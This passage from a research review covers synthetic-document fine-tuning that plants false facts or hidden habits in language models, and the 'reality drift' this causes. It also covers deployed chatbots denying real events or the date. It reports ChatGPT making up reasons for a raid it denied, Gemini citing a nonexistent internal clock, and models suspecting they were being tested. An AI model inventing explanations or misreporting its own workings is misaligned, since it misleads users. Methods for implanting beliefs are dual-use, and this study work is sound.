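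Training on a fact often still had an effect after the model forgot it. In 54 cases, the model failed every question about a fact taught by repetition after the full sequence. In the median case, a sentence stating the fact kept 69% of the log-probability it had originally gained from training. About 69% of the wrong answers contained something from a later fact. For example, the model might answer a question about a strange metal with whatever it had learned most recently.

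In these errors, newer facts interfere with older ones, whereas the gravity model returns to a belief from pretraining. To a developer who updates a chatbot every month, both would look as if the update had failed, but they call for different remedies. Training on more documents about the fact may help if the model returns to an old belief, and making later updates more varied may help if they are interfering with the fact.

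Even with varied examples, training on twenty facts lowered the model's average score on a small set of mathematics, knowledge and formatting questions from 81.0% to 62.3%. The model also became worse at using unfamiliar facts supplied in the prompt. It may therefore have lost some answers because its reasoning weakened, even where it retained the fact.

### Losing the line between real and fictional

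Training on false documents can also change what a model accepts about subjects the documents never mention. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, measured this with an unfinished answer. They asked a model "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional?", began its reply with "It is", and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional". Tavoxidine is an invented name that did not appear in the training documents. If R is the probability of "real" and F the probability of "fictional", the score is

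p = R / (R + F)

They averaged p over several phrasings and system prompts. They then compared real things, well-known fictional things, and names they had made up.

Most of the models in Nutter and colleagues' study had learned a hidden habit, such as favouring animal welfare, from synthetic documents that mentioned invented companies and people. Before this training, Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, the android manufacturer in *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance of being real, and afterwards it gave 53%. Its estimate for Harry Potter rose from 1% to 55%. The researchers call this reality drift.

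The damage depends on when the training takes place. The usual practice is to apply SDF to a finished chat model. Nutter and colleagues instead trained the correction on the pretrained model, before any chat training, and added it to the finished one. They call this grafting. If θ stands for a model's weights and Δ for the correction, the grafted model is

θ_chat + Δ = θ_pretrained + Δ + (θ_chat − θ_pretrained)

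The right-hand side starts with the pretrained model, adds what it learned from the documents, and then adds the change that chat training had already made. Grafting lowered the figure for the Tyrell Corporation to 18% and the figure for Harry Potter to 25%.

A separate experiment supports the idea that timing matters. The researchers trained one Qwen model on the documents first, then gave it a short course of chat training. Its belief in made-up names was only 5 percentage points higher than that of a model that had never seen the documents. Belief in made-up names reached 61% when SDF came after chat training and 50% with grafting, so grafting removed only part of the damage in this case.

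Nutter and colleagues also taught Qwen3-14B five false facts, in an experiment closer to those on self-contradiction. Before training, the average scores for real and made-up things differed by 87 points. Ordinary SDF reduced the gap to 67, while grafting left it at 81. Agreement with the false facts was 93% after ordinary SDF and 82% after grafting. At an earlier stage of the ordinary training, agreement was 84% but the gap was only 60, so weaker agreement does not explain why the gap stayed larger after grafting.

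In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger repeated the test on 25 Qwen3-8B models that had each learned one false fact. The average score for unfamiliar invented things rose from 0.8% to 34%. Well-known fiction rose only from 0.2% to 6%, far less than in Nutter and colleagues' models with hidden habits. Confidence in real things did not fall. The single model they had trained on many tagged facts scored invented things at 12%, so it kept more of the original distinction.

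The models may have treated famous fiction differently because their training documents differed. The documents about hidden habits describe many invented organisations, while those about a single false fact may describe fewer. The two groups also used different models and amounts of text, so their results do not show which difference was responsible.

The masked tag that Slocum and colleagues put before each document partly protects a model from accepting things that do not exist. In Nutter and colleagues' models, it lowered the average score for made-up names from 59% to 28%, but it also made the models show the trained habit less often, by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Dropping the tag to make a new fact more salient may therefore make a model more willing to accept made-up things.

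Reality drift makes belief harder to measure. A model may agree with a cubic law partly because it has learned that law and partly because it has become less sceptical in general. The evidence is mixed on whether the model becomes more credulous or just less certain. Nutter and colleagues' Qwen models gave invented things much higher scores in their unfinished answers. But on a truth probe, most of the change came from real things, which fell from 76% to 60%, while invented things rose only from 45% to 50%.

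Grafting could test how much general credulity contributes. A researcher could teach the cubic law to one model by ordinary SDF and to another by grafting, stopping when both agreed with it equally often on open questions, and then ask both to criticise a text that states the law. If the grafted model rejected the law more often, the ordinary model's greater credulity would partly explain why its belief in the law survives criticism.

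## Deployed chatbots that deny recent events or the date

On January 3, 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, an editor at WIRED asked several chatbots about the raid. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and added that the United States had not invaded Venezuela. That version of ChatGPT had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, about sixteen months before the raid, according to *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), published in CJR by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism.

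Gary Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that ChatGPT also listed reasons someone might think the raid had happened: "sensational headlines", misinformation on social media, and people mistaking sanctions or criminal charges for military action. It had no information about the coverage, so it must have made these reasons up. Perplexity, a search service built on language models, replied that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Claude and Google's chatbot answered correctly.

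When the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, it searched the web and gave the right answer. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR blames the system that determines when to search. Searches are slow and expensive, so chatbots don't run one for every question. Marcus got correct answers within hours of the first reports and assumed that OpenAI had patched the problem. Perplexity's spokesperson told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which may have led it to answer from old data.

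### A fact the model never learned

This is the first of the three look-alike cases, in which the model never stored the fact. OpenAI had not trained the model on the raid, so its weights contained no new fact that conflicted with the old one, that Maduro governed Venezuela. A web search adds the news to the prompt, but any conflict is then between the prompt and the weights. Either way, the model is not contradicting something it learned in fine-tuning.

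The cutoff explains why ChatGPT had no information about the raid, but not why it denied that the raid had happened. Suppose a president has a 1% chance of losing power each month. Over sixteen months, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%, even before counting the user's question as evidence that something happened. A model using the correct date should therefore have said that it had no information after September 2024. If it instead treated its cutoff month as the present, the chance would be only 1%, and a denial would seem much safer.

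This also complicates the claim in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that a model has no prior to overcome for facts dated after its cutoff. ChatGPT's training data could not have included reports of the raid, but it would have included many texts that named Maduro as president.

### Gemini and the year 2024

Users of Google's Gemini models have reported similar denials of the date. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a thread on Google's developer forum, a user described telling the model that it was April 3, 2025. The model's reasoning listed a typo as the most likely explanation. It replied that its "internal system clock", which language models do not have, showed April 3, 2024, and suggested that the user's computer clock might be wrong. Another user pointed out that models in AI Studio, Google's site for developers, cannot look up the date unless someone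 turns on a tool for it, whereas the Gemini app has such tools.

A reply in *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, a later thread on the same forum, recommends putting the date in the prompt. This doesn't always work. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, the system prompt gave the date as November 18, 2025, but Gemini 3 Pro took that date to be in the future, treated the user's nonfiction newsletter as fiction, and doubted that GPT-5 was a real model.

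Search results don't always remove the doubt either. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), a user asked Gemini 3.0 Pro who led the US Department of War. It correctly named Pete Hegseth, but it wrote in its reasoning that the search results looked like "alternate reality or satire" because they came from 2026. For another question, it reasoned that the results were probably simulated and that someone was testing it. The user found its final answers nearly always reasonable. The reverse happened in the *Naruto* trace, where the model recalled the new fact in its reasoning but rejected it in its answer.

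Outdated knowledge can also change a model's output when the user hasn't asked a factual question. In another post on Google's developer forum, a user describes using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to remove filler words and fix punctuation in speech transcripts. The model changed "Sonnet 5", the name of a newer Claude model, to "Sonnet 3.5".

These reports show that such failures happen, but they are weak evidence of how often, because people usually post only the strange answers. They often leave out whether search was on or what the system prompt was, and Google may show only a summary of the model's reasoning. Companies also change their products without notice, so others may not be able to reproduce a failure. The model's explanation of its mistake doesn't help, as the imaginary clock shows.

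### Tracing the doubt to fine-tuning

The best-documented case is Google's Gemini. In *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, Google DeepMind researchers used 800 prompts to ask Gemini to summarise documents dated 2026. Another model judged whether Gemini's reasoning or answer expressed doubt that the year was 2026. The researchers wanted to know whether this doubt came from pretraining or from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate sample responses.

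They took the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash and 10,000 prompts from the fine-tuning data of OLMo 3, an open model that did not show the doubt. When they trained Gemini on responses written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, it doubted the date. When they used the responses from OLMo's training data instead, the doubt did not persist. Responses written by two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, gave a similar result. The pretrained model and the prompts were the same each time, so old pretraining data cannot be the whole explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses must have caused the doubt, or at least failed to remove it.

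For 734 of the prompts, Gemini's or OLMo's response mentioned a date. Training on Gemini's responses to these prompts and OLMo's to the rest was enough to produce the doubt, while using OLMo's for these and Gemini's for the rest removed it. But deleting the 734 prompts when the rest of the data came from Gemini had almost no effect. Google DeepMind's researchers think the doubt fits the rest of Gemini's responses so well that the model picks it up without the most obvious examples. A developer trying to remove the doubt would therefore do better to replace the 734 responses than to delete them.

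These experiments used models that had not gone through Google's full training, but Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that Gemini models with only supervised fine-tuning behaved much like the production versions on a range of other safety tests. Doubt about the date may not be specific to Google's models. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post reported a quick test in which Google's open Gemma models doubted the date, but not much more than a Qwen model did.

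### "Unknown" or "fabricated"

In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, about 20 dated events from 2026 without letting them search. Every model answered "unknown" to all 20. But when Zhang and Stadie showed models genuine news passages and asked whether the passages were fabricated, the models answered yes for nearly half.

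The second question suggests that something may be wrong, as Slocum and colleagues' requests for criticism do. It also asks for a verdict, whereas the first lets the model say it doesn't know. The models' suspicion of true news did little to protect them from false news. When Zhang and Stadie put one fabricated article in the prompt, the models reversed 74–82% of the forecasts that had contradicted it.

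Developers can train a model to admit ignorance. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) describes training data for a model with a fictional cutoff of December 2035. Each example pairs a question about an invented event with a preferred and a dispreferred answer. For events dated 2036 or later, the preferred answer says that the event comes after the model's cutoff. For events dated between 2030 and 2035, it says that the model has no record of the event. The dispreferred answer always accepts the event and makes up a detail. This teaches a model not to accept false premises, but it doesn't directly penalise denying a real event, as ChatGPT did in the Maduro case.

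### Finding a model's real cutoff

To tell whether a model never learned about an event or learned about it and then denied it, researchers need to know when its training data end. Developers' published dates are an imperfect guide. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) estimate the date by testing a model on news events. They had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news stories published between 2021 and 2025, then checked these by hand and kept 1,713, about seven a week, whose answers were hard to predict. One question asks who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. The prompt tells the tested model to write "I don't know" if it can't answer, and another model scores each answer from 0 to 2.

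An algorithm then puts the scores in order of date and divides them into periods, choosing the boundaries that minimise

Σ C(period) + β × (number of boundaries)

where C measures how poorly a single average fits the scores in a period, and β is a penalty that discourages unnecessary boundaries. A sharp drop in the average suggests that the training data end there or become much thinner.

| Model | Cutoff given by the developer | Cutoff given by the model | Drops found in the scores | Questions declined after the last drop |
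|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 | 96% |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |

The last column again shows that a lack of knowledge need not lead to denial. Users found models of Gemini 2.5 Flash's generation insisting that the year was 2024, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash declined almost every question about later events when the prompt offered "I don't know" as an answer. gpt-oss-120b attempted most of them. The scores may miss some denials, because the grading model can accept a plausible but outdated answer. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of an answer that the boxer George Foreman, who died in March 2025, "is still alive as of 2025".

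Many models' scores drop twice. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 points on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events between then and December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have first trained it on data up to early 2023 and then added a more limited set of newer texts. Coverage of the last few months would be thin anyway, because people keep writing about an event for years after it happens.

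For events in this thinly covered period, a deployed model may resemble one that has had too little fine-tuning. It may have been trained on a few reports that an official resigned but thousands of older texts that name that person as the officeholder. Training would then have shifted the model only slightly towards the new fact, so denials of events from these months are more likely than the Maduro case to be real self-contradictions. *LLMLagBench* asks each question only once, so it cannot detect such contradictions.

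Thin coverage of the months before a cutoff also makes it harder to classify facts as before-cutoff or after-cutoff. An event in November 2023 falls before Meta's published cutoff for Llama 3.3 70B, Slocum and colleagues' main model, but the model seems to contain little information about events after September.

### Two versions of the current year

A model's idea of the current date can itself be updated only in part. To show this, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured it in two ways. The stated year is the average answer to ten prompts that ask for the current year. The implied year comes from verb tenses. The model continues the phrase "In 1960 there" or "In 2040 there", and the implied year is the first year y for which

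P(was or were | y) < P(is, are or will | y)

In 13 pretrained models, the implied year was within 0.85 years of the training cutoff on average. The stated year became consistent only with fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, OLMo 2 1B gave widely varying years that averaged 2011, and afterwards it answered 2023 every time. The implied and stated years were then both close to the end of the training data. A model that assumes the present is near its training cutoff would have reason to treat later events as predictions or fiction.

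The researchers then tried to make OLMo 2 1B treat other years as the current one. They fine-tuned one version with the current year in its system prompt, then changed that year to each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The stated year matched the year in the prompt 94.6% of the time, and the implied year matched it 1.7% of the time. They also fine-tuned eight versions on ordinary chat data in which they had shifted every year by a fixed amount. Finally, they edited the weights directly, using ROME to change the stated year and MEMIT to change the implied one.

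| Method | Target 1988: stated, implied | Target 2041: stated, implied | Target 2223: stated, implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year in the system prompt | 1988, 2022 | 2041, 2024 | 2223, 2023 |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 1988, 2020 | 2041, 2040 | 2223, 2022 |
| Editing the stated year | 1988, 2023 | 2041, 2020 | 2223, 2020 |
| Editing the implied year | 2023, 1988 | 2023, 2041 | 2022, 2223 |

Fine-tuning brought the stated year to within a year of the target in all eight versions but barely changed the implied year, which matched the target exactly in only one. Editing the implied year brought it to within six years of every target, while the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023.

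The two measures appear to depend on different computations. In OLMo 2 7B, van Adrichem and colleagues found that a single direction in the activations at the year's last token controlled the tense. When they replaced the activation along this direction with the one for another year, the tense usually changed to match. They found no comparable mechanism for the stated year, because the tokens and layers that mattered varied with the question's wording.

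The 1.7% figure overstates the problem for a chatbot that is a year or two out of date. Most of the 351 target years were decades or centuries from the training data, and the implied year always stayed between 2019 and 2030. When the system prompt gave the year as 2029, the implied year was also 2029. The figure also comes from a model with only 1 billion parameters. Qwen3.5-27B's stated year matched the target every time, and its implied year matched for 53% of targets. No other model tested reached 40% on the implied year.

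This is still the closest link between deployed chatbots and partial updating. A model fine-tuned on shifted years can give 1988 as the current year while using verb tenses that fit 2020. Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour might have a similar cause, if the date in its system prompt changed the year it would state but not its other expectations about the present. This is a conjecture, since van Adrichem and colleagues tested neither Gemini nor denials of events. A researcher could test it by taking a model that dismisses news from 2026 as fiction, editing only its implied year, and checking whether it then accepts the news.
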